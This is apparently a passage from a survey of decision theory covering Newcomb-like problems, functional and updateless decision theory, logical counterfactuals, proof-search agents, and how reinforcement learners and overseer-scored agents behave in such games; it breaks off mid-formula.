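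Ahmed and Price also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. An evidential theorist can defend Mary the same way they would defend the machine that pays after getting the scandal letter. Mary knows which announcement she heard, and among bettors who heard the same one, those who back the Red Sox do better.

This reply is consistent with taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the player doesn't know whether she is among the people with a full box or those with an empty one. But it shows that pointing to who ends up richer does little to settle which theory is right, since two-boxers also do better both among people with full boxes and among people with empty ones. Evidential theorists group players by what the players know, causal theorists group them by what the players can't influence, and someone comparing policies doesn't group them at all. Each approach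 makes a different theory look best.

Weatherson's own example avoids announcements about the player's future choice. A fair coin lands, and the player sees it but a demon doesn't. She says "Up" or "Down", and then the demon guesses how the coin landed. He is an almost perfect predictor of her strategy and wants only to guess correctly. If her answer tells him nothing about the coin, he guesses at random. She gets these payoffs, in units of utility:

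| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, she says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "Up". After tails, an evidential reasoner expects 44 from saying "Down", because the demon will have foreseen it and will guess tails. Saying "Up" would mean that she says it however the coin lands, so the demon would guess at random and she would average 34, so she says "Down". The demon therefore knows that "Up" means heads, so she never gets the 400 and averages 42 overall.

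A player who always says "Up" averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4, or 127. One version of causal decision theory, which Gallow defends, recommends exactly this. After tails, "Up" is better by 12 if the demon predicted "Up" and worse by only 4 if he predicted "Down". (Other versions of the causal rule side with the evidential theorist here, which is one reason Weatherson thinks "causal decision theory" names a family of theories.)

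If the 400 is replaced with *x*, the player who always says "Up" averages (108 + *x*) / 4, which is less than 42 when *x* is below 60. So *x* determines which theory makes its followers richer. But *x* is a payoff after heads, where the two theories agree, and neither theory uses it after tails, where they disagree. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists can't coherently use the argument from riches. He doesn't extend the conclusion to theories that evaluate more than the consequences of the present choice. A policy selector takes *x* into account and says "Up" after tails only when *x* is large enough to justify it.

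Ian Wells had given an earlier example of this kind, and Ahmed objected that its evidential and causal players had different evidence about their own later choices. In Weatherson's game, both players know that they would have said "Up" after heads, and both have the same evidence when they see tails.

### Punishing a theory by name

Anyone can make a theory's followers poorer than other people by paying $1,000 to everybody who doesn't hold it. If this counted against a theory, every theory would fail. So people who want to judge theories by their results need to restrict the comparison to *fair* games.

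Greene would test decision theories much as a pharmacologist tests drugs, by varying one thing and holding fixed everything independent of it. He follows the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if a partner in another room said the same. Guessing at random wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and win more often, and Schelling counted the successful rule as rational, whatever the reasoning behind it.

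For Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what the experimenter varies. Taking both boxes wins by $1,000 if she varies the act, but theories that recommend one box win easily if she varies the decision theory. MacDermott and colleagues describe similar trials, in which an experimenter randomly assigns players either acts or decision rules. When she assigns acts, the predictor must not be able to foresee the assignment. Greene thinks that one-boxers and two-boxers really disagree about what to vary, and that the debate over definitions of expected utility is a distraction.

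He sets three conditions for a proper test. The players' beliefs must be accurate, they must have unlimited time to think, and the rewards must not essentially depend on which theory a player holds. A demon who kills all causal decision theorists violates the last condition. Their deaths are not evidence against their theory, just as poisoning every patient who takes a flu drug wouldn't show that the drug fails.

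The definition of losing used for the table has the same effect. If the demon responds only to a player's theory, the player can't raise her payoff by adopting another policy, so she hasn't lost. A causal theorist does lose in Newcomb's problem under this definition, because if she made an exception and took one box, she would probably find it full.

But this depends on how the predictor works. Suppose he only asks players whether they are causal theorists and leaves the box empty if they say yes. As long as causal theorists always follow their theory, he predicts as accurately as someone who foresees their acts. But a causal theorist who made an exception would still find the box empty. As with the insurer who looks only at age and postcode, the predictor's accuracy doesn't settle whether the game is fair.

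A causal theorist might want a narrower restriction, to games in which a player's way of deciding affects her payoff only through what she does. Nearly everyone could accept that as a description of ordinary choices, and Sjölander has proved that the causal rule does at least as well as the evidential rule in such games. But this restriction would also exclude Newcomb's problem, the hitchhiker and all the blackmail games. Greene's restriction includes these games, and policy selection can't lose any of them.

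So choosing between the two restrictions begs the question if the aim is to prove which act is rational. But one may still be more useful than the other. Drivers, insurers and blackmailers respond to what they think people will do, and a restriction that excludes such cases leaves out much of what a decision theory might have to handle.

Greene finds none of the older theories satisfactory by his own test. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" keeps her resolutions, so she takes one box only if she had the chance to resolve to do so before the prediction. Under Meacham's theory, an agent does what she would have bound herself to do before she had any evidence. If she judges that commitment by its causal effects, she needs a probability, prior to all evidence, that she is living before the prediction rather than after it. Against a nearly perfect predictor, she takes both boxes if that probability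 is below 0.001, and it's hard to see how she would arrive at such a number.

### Rational acts and agents worth building

A designer who picks a machine's decision rule before the predictor makes its forecast is in the same position as the programmer who writes the program that two copies will run. Even by the causal rule, she should compare policy values. She can therefore believe without contradiction that taking both boxes is rational and that she should build a machine that takes one.

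Lewis's reply requires this kind of separation, since he thinks rational people can foreseeably end up poorer than irrational ones. Gallow's Chloe accepts it openly when she says the world can predictably punish rationality. Weatherson in effect accepts it too. He says the argument from riches is about which theory one would have been best off adopting originally, and he treats that as separate from what to choose now.

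David Gauthier originally rejected the separation, holding that if a disposition is rational to have, it is rational to act on it. According to Greene, he later retreated to the view that one should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves one better off than never having adopted it. The hitchhiker should still pay, because without her plan she would have died in the desert. But if the market virus is released against a machine that planned to refuse, refusing costs the machine $150 million. Without the plan it would have paid $100 million, so on Gauthier's later view it should give in.

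Greene says the rational act is the one recommended by the most successful theory. He thinks this explains why many people who work on artificial intelligence would take only one box even when both boxes are transparent. They are asking which decision procedure does best, so an argument about the effects of a single act doesn't persuade them.

If a predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, the agent's decision theory can't have influenced it. Greene says that such a game tests the "agent generator", meaning whatever produced the agent, and has no bearing on the agent's own rationality. But a programmer is an agent generator, so she has to care about the result even if Greene wouldn't count a loss against her machine's rationality. If a predictor reads the machine's source code before anyone has switched it on, her choice of decision rule may well have caused the prediction.

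## Functional and updateless decision theory, and where they fail

A programmer can compare policies game by game when choosing a machine's decision rule before any predictor reads the code. Several proposals try to turn that comparison into one rule that the machine can apply itself, even long after a predictor has read its code.

### From timeless to functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, discussed his timeless decision theory online before publishing a full account in 2010. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of the abstract computation it carries out, wherever that computation runs. The agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with a copy of itself. But before comparing its options, it updates on what it has seen, so it keeps its $100 in the counterfactual mugging once it knows the coin landed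 tails.

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, doesn't update on observations. Soares and Fallenstein find two ideas in it: policy selection and the *logical counterfactual*, a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output that it does not give. They credit the second idea to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box. Policy selection isn't enough by itself. A machine that selects policies by their causal effects still pays in the Retro Blackmail problem, where the researcher with the market virus works from the machine's original code.

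In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory as a single rule. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results.

They call the connection between such a function and the things that follow its output *subjunctive dependence*. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends causally on the calculator, which is one kind of subjunctive dependence. A calculator in Tokyo working on the same sum has no causal link to the one in Paris, but both displays depend on the same arithmetic. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

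A predictor who models an agent's reasoning is like the Tokyo calculator, because the prediction and the act both depend on what that reasoning concludes. The lesion in the smoking problem doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. An agent using functional decision theory therefore takes one box and smokes, a combination that Gibbard and Harper thought no consistent person could choose.

### The formula

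The functional rule looks much like the causal one:

$$\text{FDT}(P,G,x) = \underset{a \in \mathcal{A}}{\text{argmax}}\; E\big(V \mid do(\text{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x}) = a)\big)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- *P* is the agent's probability distribution.
- *G* is a graph of what depends on what, including what depends on the outputs of computations.
- *x* is everything the agent has observed.
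- *a* is an act, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of acts available.
- *V* is the utility of the outcome, and *E* is its average.
- *do* is an intervention, as in the causal rule.
- The underlined letters stand for their actual values, so the expression in the *do* brackets names a variable in the agent's own model, the output of this very calculation.
- "argmax" picks the act with the highest score.

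The causal rule sets the node for the physical act, while the functional rule sets the node for the function's output, which has arrows to the act and to any prediction or copy of it. The observation *x* is an input to the function, but the average also includes cases where the agent doesn't observe *x*. An agent looking at a full transparent box therefore still counts the cases where the predictor left it empty.

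In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, setting the output to "one box" makes the closed box full with probability 0.99, and setting it to "both" makes it full with probability 0.01. The two outputs therefore score $990,000 and $11,000, which are the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers, so the agent takes one box.

For the letter about the scandal, *x* is the letter's arrival. Setting the output to "pay" changes what the researcher predicts, and therefore the cases in which she sends the letter, but it leaves the probability of a scandal at 0.4%. Each option's score therefore equals the value of that policy before the letter arrives, which is −$100.2 million for paying and −$0.6 million for refusing, so the agent refuses.

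The table adds functional decision theory's choices to the earlier comparison of games. Its last column gives the value of the losing choice that causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or both make.

| Game | Functional theory's choice | Policy value | Value of the losing choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes one box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Cooperates | 2 | 1 |
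| Smoking lesion (half the people have it) | Smokes | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| Letter about the scandal | Refuses to pay | −$0.6 million | −$100.2 million |
| Damascus, with a coin for sale | Buys the coin | 4 | 0.1 |
| Two boxes at a dollar each | Buys neither | $0 | −$0.25 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pays | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |
| Newcomb's problem, transparent boxes | Leaves the $1,000 | $990,010 | $11,000 |
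| Market virus | Refuses to pay | $0 | −$100 million |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pays | $4,950 | $0 |
| Market virus, original code | Accepts the repair | $0 | −$100 million |

Functional decision theory loses none of these games, as expected, because in each one its formula maximises the same quantity that defines losing. These results are a good reason to want such a rule, but they don't show that anyone can calculate the formula's right-hand side for a real machine.

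The formula also doesn't fully specify how several agents with different observations should coordinate. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects a policy instead of an act. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes a game where the two versions seem to differ. A thousand copies of a deterministic agent each know their own serial number. Any of them can pay $1 to volunteer, and if at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1 million.

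If each agent considers only its own act, loops expects nobody to volunteer, so they all get nothing. An agent that selects policies could choose "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does", which is worth about $999,000 to an agent that doesn't yet know its number. Agent number 1 then pays a dollar and gets nothing, although it cares only about its own money. Picking any of the other 999 agents to volunteer has the same value, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify how to break the tie. Identical programs would presumably all break it the same way, but programs from different developers might not, and then several agents could volunteer, or none.

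### Searching for a proof

Soares and Fallenstein describe two partial attempts to make logical counterfactuals precise. One uses a graph like *G*, but they say it isn't clear how to represent logical relations in a graph, or how a change at one node should spread to the others. The other attempt does without a graph. It treats the environment as a program E() and the agent as a program A(), and A() works like this:

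```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each policy p:
        if some proof of length L or less shows "if A() = p, then E() = o":
            return p
return a default policy
```

The first line starts with the outcome the agent most prefers, and the second goes through the policies that might produce it. The third searches for a proof that the outcome follows if the agent's program returns that policy, and the limit L ensures that the search ends. If the search finds a proof, the agent adopts the policy at once and never considers worse outcomes. The last line covers the case where the search finds no such proof.

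In Retro Blackmail, the possible outcomes are losing nothing, $100 million or $150 million, and the policies are accepting or declining the repair. E() contains A() twice, once as the machine and once as the instance whose choice the researcher works out from the original code. The search begins with losing nothing. If A() returns "accept", the instance accepts too, so the researcher expects the machine to refuse payment and doesn't release the virus. This is a short proof that accepting leads to no loss, so the machine accepts.

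A machine that uses causal decision theory declines because it might accept while the instance declines. The proof search gives that possibility no weight, because A() would have to return two different policies.

The weakness is that in ordinary logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. The machine accepts the repair, so "A() = decline" is false. Therefore "if A() = decline, then the machine loses nothing" and "if A() = decline, then the machine wins a trillion dollars" are both true. Running A() step by step and recording that it returns "accept" proves either one.

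Searching from the best outcome down gives some protection. Proofs that trace the entire search are normally longer than L. If there were a short proof that declining leads to no loss, the machine might find it, decline, and suffer a loss. This would contradict the proof, which is impossible if the proof system proves only truths. So when the machine acts on a proof, that proof is right about the policy the machine adopts, even though the machine can prove nonsense about the others.

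Other ways of searching don't have this protection. Imagine a program that can take $5 or $10, and that takes $5 as soon as it proves this statement: "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing". If it finds a proof, it takes the $5. The second half of the statement then has a false premise, so the whole statement is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that if a theory can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. So a proof does exist, and if the program comes across it before any other relevant proof, it leaves $10 on the table for $5. (With a limit on proof length, the argument needs a bounded version of the theorem.)

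transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, turns the problem into a lawsuit. SophistBot, a robot that guarantees the shortest route, takes an hour to deliver a pizza. The customer produces a route that would have taken 15 minutes. SophistBot answers that if it had taken that route, the delivery would have taken six hours. Since a deterministic robot could not have taken the other route, logic alone can't convict it of a falsehood. The customer evidently means something else by "if", and the proof search has no way to express it.

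### A game that favours the worse predictor

A more capable searcher can do worse than a less capable one, even when its proofs are sound. Vladimir Slepnev devised a game in which a human and a machine each write down a whole number up to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The machine can predict the human perfectly, and the human knows this.

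The human expects the machine to foresee whatever he writes and take what is left, so he writes 9. He doesn't write 10 because the machine would then get nothing whatever it wrote, and would have no reason to choose a number that lets him collect. The machine works out that he has written 9 and can prove that writing 1 earns $1 and anything larger earns nothing, so it writes 1. If the human had been unsure whether the machine could foresee his number, he might have settled for 5.

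The machine could adopt a policy of writing 5 against anyone who asks for more than 5. If the human can foresee that policy, he should write 5, and the machine gets $5. But he may write 9 because he assumes that good predictors give way, in which case the machine gets nothing. Let *r* be the probability that the human responds to the machine's actual policy. Holding out earns the machine an expected 5*r* dollars and giving way earns it $1, so holding out is better when *r* is above 0.2.

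The machine concedes because its proof search has already shown that the human writes 9. Under policy selection, an agent sets aside its observations, but the machine calculated the 9 rather than observing it. To get the $5, it would have to choose its policy before doing that calculation, and the updateless theories don't specify which calculations an agent should postpone.

### Schwarz's referee report

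Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) presents objections he had made while refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He had recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper.

Schwarz starts with a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you pay her $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain you will never be in such a situation again. Under functional decision theory, you refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that this isn't much of an objection to someone who finds refusal rational, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

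LessWrong commenter dxu replied that Schwarz assumes "you" are the real victim. The person considering the demand might be a hypothetical version of you in the blackmailer's reasoning, whose decision determines whether the real you ever gets the demand. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. Schwarz may have less right to be sure if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation, but dxu's reply then works only if the simulated victim cares what happens to the real one. A defender of the theory quoted in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* accepts this. He says that if he is in a simulation, he wants the version of himself outside it to be happy too, and he thinks every decision theory gets into trouble with agents who care only about the instance they are. His answer helps agents who share his values, but not the selfish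 copies for whom the theory was also supposed to work.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on results. They suggest it would be strange to hide textbooks on the correct decision theory from people one loves for fear that they would learn it and do worse. Schwarz replies that it depends on how one measures "worse". Among people who are already being blackmailed, those who pay do better. He would compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, and he thinks selfish causal agents generally do better on that test. He accepts that functional agents will often do better if the test is an engineer's question of which rule earns the most over a lifetime, but he sees no guarantee of it. Functional decision theory doesn't resolve this old dispute over which players to compare.

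His Procreation case is more troublesome, because it doesn't involve a predictor. A man would be miserable if he had children. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not exist at all.

Some invented utilities show how the calculation works. Let a childless life be worth 100, a life with children 20 and never existing 0, and let *q* be the probability that the man would never have been born if the theory recommended against children. The functional scores are:

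- have children: 20
- don't have children: 100(1 − *q*)

Having children scores higher when *q* is above 0.8. A causal agent in the same position doesn't have children and gets 100.

A commenter objected that the case may be impossible, because if the father's situation really was the same, then the father's own father must have faced it too, and so on back to an ancestor who did not. Schwarz answered that he intended only a probable connection between father and son, and that he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which functional agents do better here. Whether the man loses by the earlier definition depends on what it means to change his policy. If it changes only what he does, he gives up 80 units for nothing, but if it also changes what the shared procedure recommends to his father, he chose well. The prisoner's dilemma against a copy raises the same question, though it seems much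 more natural to say that two copies share one procedure than that a man and his father do.

Schwarz also has a different suggestion for building successful agents, which is to leave the causal rule alone and change what they care about. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones get 5 years each if both confess and 1 year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. A clone who counts the other's years as heavily as her own sees these totals:

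| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| Confesses | 10 years | 10 years |

Even a causal agent would stay silent, because doing so is never worse and may be much better. Similarly, an agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission won't pay a blackmailer. Schwarz concedes that his caring causal agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours.

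### MacAskill's bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill published a critique of functional decision theory in 2019. Its best-known example, which *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* retells, makes the consequences of ignoring what one sees more severe. The last person in the universe has to take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box costs her $100. The left-hand box is free, but she can see a live bomb in it that will kill her if she takes it. A predictor put the bomb there only if it predicted that she would take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and nobody will ever predict her again.

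Functional decision theory recommends the box with the bomb. Let *D* be how bad dying is for her, in dollars. The expected costs of the two policies are:

- take the left-hand box on seeing a bomb: *D* / 10²⁴
- take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb: almost exactly $100

The first is smaller unless *D* is above 10²⁶ dollars. Almost everyone with that policy finds no bomb and saves $100. The rare person who does find one knowingly dies to save $100.

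Defenders can point out that the case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, but as with the transparent boxes, this shows only that an agent should decide both cases the same way.

The verdict also depends heavily on the stated error rate. No real person could be that certain of it, and someone who saw the bomb would have far more reason to doubt the story than to believe the predictor had made such a rare mistake. If dying is as bad as losing $10 million, taking the right-hand box is the better policy if the overall chance that people like her find a bomb anyway exceeds one in 100,000. A functional agent with realistic doubts might therefore pay the $100. But this avoids the verdict only by changing the example, and anyone who thinks the bomb refutes the theory can insist on the original numbers.

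MacAskill also asks what makes two physical processes count as computing the same function. Suppose a foreign calculator works like an ordinary one but displays a minus sign exactly where the ordinary one doesn't. It might be computing a different function, or the same function in a notation where a minus sign marks positive numbers, and its wiring doesn't determine which. If the answer depends on how people read the display, then whether one agent's choice depends subjunctively on another's may also depend on interpretation.

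*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* treats this as one of the theory's two unsolved problems, separate from logical counterfactuals. Until someone explains when two agents are similar enough, we could at best build "Self-FDT", which cooperates reliably only with copies that have identical source code. Self-FDT would cover two instances of one program, but not a human predictor with a rough idea of how the program thinks.

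He raises a related worry about predictors that change gradually. The functional agent has no reason to leave the $1,000 if the predictor uses only her nationality, but she does if it models her reasoning. Somewhere between these cases, functional decision theory's advice has to switch, perhaps without any change in the predictor's accuracy. This worry seems less damaging, because the causal rule's advice can also switch when a tiny physical change determines whether an act has some effect.

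### Whether logical counterfactuals exist

When an agent using functional decision theory considers what would happen if its function gave a different output, it supposes something mathematically impossible, like 6288 + 1048 not equaling 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a good account of such suppositions their theory's main drawback relative to causal decision theory, but they consider the problem technical rather than philosophical. People reason comfortably about what would follow if a famous conjecture were false, even though that supposition may well be contradictory.

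Schwarz doubts that this helps. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, and a contradiction entails everything. By the same reasoning, if functional decision theory recommended both boxes, the closed box would be empty and would also hold a million dollars. To avoid this, the agent has to stop drawing some valid inferences, and then the probabilities it assigns may no longer obey the laws of probability. It also isn't clear whether supposing that the function gave a different answer to one problem would change its answers to others. If it would, the theory could recommend an act because of what some other act would achieve in a different situation.

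In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek likewise treats the theory's lack of an account of impossible suppositions as a separate challenge from its counterintuitive verdicts.

Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, goes further. (In the fable, the mice agree that somebody should put a bell on the cat, but none of them can do it.) Her target is the formula itself, not timeless or updateless decision theory in general. The argument starts from these points:

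1. To score an act, the formula needs to know what would happen if a particular computation returned that act.
2. The computation returns only one act. For every other act, the agent has to suppose that a program returns something it doesn't return. Taylor calls this a *computational logical counterfactual*.
3. Any mathematical theory strong enough to reason about programs, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, can prove what a program that finishes actually returns.

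Adding the supposition to such a theory therefore produces a contradiction, from which every statement follows. One could give up some of the arithmetic to avoid the contradiction, but there are many ways to do so. One might suppose that the last step of the calculation came out differently, or the first step, or that the rules of addition have an exception. These choices could lead to different conclusions about a predictor or a copy, and there is no arithmetical reason to prefer one.

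Causal interventions don't have this problem to the same degree. If someone claims that a switch controls a lamp, other people can test the claim by flipping the switch. Nobody can test what else would change if a fixed program returned a different output on the same input, because editing the program makes it a different program. Taylor concludes that computational logical counterfactuals do not exist, that the question of how to find them isn't well posed, and that the formula is therefore undefined. She also defends the weaker claim that the problem is difficult, impossible or ill-posed, and in any case philosophical.

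Yudkowsky and Soares's point about conjectures offers a partial answer. While the agent is still deliberating, it doesn't know what its function will return, so it can consider each output without contradicting anything it has proved. It could then ask how likely a full box is given that the function returns "one box". But this is evidential reasoning about a mathematical fact, and it could bring back the misleading correlations that the formula's intervention is meant to prevent. If people with the lesion also tend to have functions that return "smoke", the agent might again avoid smoking just because not smoking would be evidence that it doesn't have the lesion.

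Other proposals change what the agent supposes. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes erasing some of the agent's information. A player who faces a perfect predictor and sees a million dollars in a transparent box can infer that she will take one box, so only one act is consistent with what she knows. If she forgets what she saw, both acts become possible again and she can compare them. It is hard to specify what she should forget, because erasing too little leaves her only one option and erasing too much changes the game. *Operationalizing FDT* instead tries to define the *do* operation for logical facts directly, using Parfit's hitchhiker as its example.

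Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) considers a robot that learns that its source code is "A" and takes act X. It later simulates A and finds that A returns X. The question is what the robot should think would have happened if it had taken Y. One option is that its source code would have been different, which is an ordinary possibility. Taylor has since become less confident in this approach. Schwarz similarly suggests in his report that the agent could suppose it is the kind of agent who chooses Y.

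Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor examines the agent's actual function, so the agent must still imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved differently. A defender of the variant could reply that the predictor would have examined different code. This works for a predictor that reads the code when the player decides, but not for a copy of the player made last week, because imagining the player with different code doesn't settle whether the copy would have it too. Whether the player cooperates depends on that.

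The best-first proof search avoids part of Taylor's criticism, because it needs only one true statement about the policy it adopts and makes no use of what it could prove about the others. A more recent example avoids suppositions about the agent's other acts altogether. transhumanist_atom_understander's *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (2026), posted in December, describes a program for the prisoner's dilemma that reads its opponent's code and then goes through all the proofs in standard arithmetic one by one. It stops when it reaches a proof of either of these statements:

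- "There is a proof that the opponent cooperates." The program then cooperates.
- "A proof that the opponent defects comes earlier in the list than a proof that I defect." The program then defects.

The program runs forever if it never reaches either proof. It defects against an opponent that always defects and cooperates with one that always cooperates, so it passes up the chance to exploit the latter. It also cooperates with a copy of itself. The author's software ran out of time on this last case, and the AI model Claude found an intermediate result that completed the argument. Löb's theorem, which leads the other program to take $5, here guarantees that the two copies can prove each other's cooperation.

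Earlier programs of this kind, from a paper by MIRI researchers, would cooperate if standard arithmetic were inconsistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. In the new version, the result would then depend on which proof came first. The program never has to evaluate what would happen if it acted differently. But its author found the two statements by brute force, without a rationale for them, and they define a player for only one game. To use this method in Newcomb's problem or against a blackmailer, someone would first have to work out which statements the program should try to prove.

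## How trained AI systems choose in these games

Each program in the previous section follows a rule that someone wrote out. Developers instead train today's AI systems on examples and rewards, so any decision theory a system may follow is a by-product of training.

### What a reward learner settles on

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. A *value-based* learner estimates how much reward each act brings. It usually takes the act with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another to check. The standard theory assumes that the reward depends only on the situation and the act. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the reward also depends on the learner's policy, which in the paper's model includes the odds of it picking each act.

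They give the example of a self-driving car whose makers test careful driving by letting the car pick a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks well worth the slightly longer journeys. But once careful cars are common, other drivers learn that these cars avoid risks and start cutting in front of them. The test missed this because it measured the effect of single careful acts rather than of a careful policy that other drivers can learn about.

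In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds 5 and the closed box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the probability *x* that the learner will take one box, but can't foresee the random draw that settles each choice. It fills the closed box with probability *x*. The average rewards are:

- taking one box: 10*x*
- taking both: 10*x* + 5

A learner with this policy therefore averages

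$$x \cdot 10x + (1-x)(10x+5) = 5 + 5x$$

which is highest, at 10, when it always takes one box. Suppose the learner starts out doing that. On the rare occasions when it tries taking both, the closed box is almost always full, and it gets 15. Its estimate for taking both rises above its estimate for taking one, so it switches. The predictor then stops filling the box, and the learner's average falls to 5. Trying one box again doesn't help, because the closed box is now almost always empty.

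Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner keeps exploring, forms accurate estimates and increasingly takes whichever act looks best, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if its acts still look best once the learner is following it. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. Against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are those that form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing alone. The only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect, so two copies trained in this way can settle only on 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

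The result is weaker for a learner that stops exploring. It requires only that the learner rate all the acts it takes as equally good. Any policy of always taking the same act meets this requirement, including always taking one box.

The same training method can produce a one-boxer or a two-boxer, depending on what the predictor it trains against can foresee. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the act itself with a fixed accuracy, even when the learner is only exploring. The learner then gets more on average by taking one box, and it learns to do so. This may be why ordinary learners chose the act with the higher expected utility in an earlier experiment on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016). Bell and colleagues consider their own version more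 realistic for machines, because someone with a program's source code may know how likely it is to choose each act without knowing which one it will choose next.

Sometimes a learner doesn't settle. In Death in Damascus, if Death can foresee the learner's odds of choosing each city but not the choice itself, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner can reach this policy if it varies its odds smoothly with its estimates, but not if it nearly always takes the option it currently rates highest. In a version where dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, the smoothly varying learners reliably ended up going to Aleppo two thirds of the time, provided that the experimenters reduced the randomness slowly enough. But in a game of rock-paper-scissors where a loss takes away ten times as many points as a win adds, against an opponent that played with the same odds,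 the learners kept swinging between the three moves. Bell and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that they never settle.

One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single acts. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work that found that learners that do this settle on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. In their version of Newcomb's problem, that policy is to take one box. They don't know how practical the remedy is for larger problems, and they left policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use on language models, to later research.

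### When an overseer gives the score

Training rewards often come from an overseer, a person or program that judges what the system did. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asks whose decision theory matters when an agent acts to maximise an overseer's score. He assumes that the score is the overseer's estimate of the resulting utility, calculated by either the evidential or the causal formula.

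Suppose an overseer in Newcomb's problem learns what the agent chose but never sees the money. With the usual sums and a 90% accurate predictor, an evidential overseer scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. A causal overseer always scores taking both boxes 1,000 higher than taking one. Since the agent's choice causes its score, causal and evidential agents will both choose whichever option their overseer scores higher.

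If the overseer sees the money, she scores what she sees, whichever theory she holds. The agent then faces Newcomb's problem with points in place of dollars, and its own theory determines the choice. When the two hold different theories, the results are:

| | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the act |
|---|---|---|
| Causal agent, evidential overseer | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
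| Evidential agent, causal overseer | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |

A causal overseer who sees only the agent's act has to choose between giving inaccurate scores and rewarding what she considers bad decisions. If the agent takes both boxes, she agrees that the closed one was probably empty, so the evidential formula gives the most accurate estimate of what the agent earned. But using that formula trains the agent to take one box, which she thinks is a mistake.

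Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's choices should have her score each act before she observes its results. This makes the scores less accurate, which may slow learning. His analysis covers a single decision by an agent that already understands its situation, and he leaves open which theory existing reinforcement learners follow. The work on value-based learners suggests that even one learning method may not always lead to the same theory.

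### An agent built to compare policies

A programmer can also avoid the problem by making the agent evaluate policies from the start. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities, and it judges each policy by how well it does under the worst of them.

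In their Newcomb's problem, the open box holds $1 and the closed box holds $10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability *p*. A predictor of accuracy *α* reads *p* and predicts one box with probability *p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*). The agent's average winnings, in dollars, are

$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha-1) + (1-\alpha)\,] + (1-p)$$

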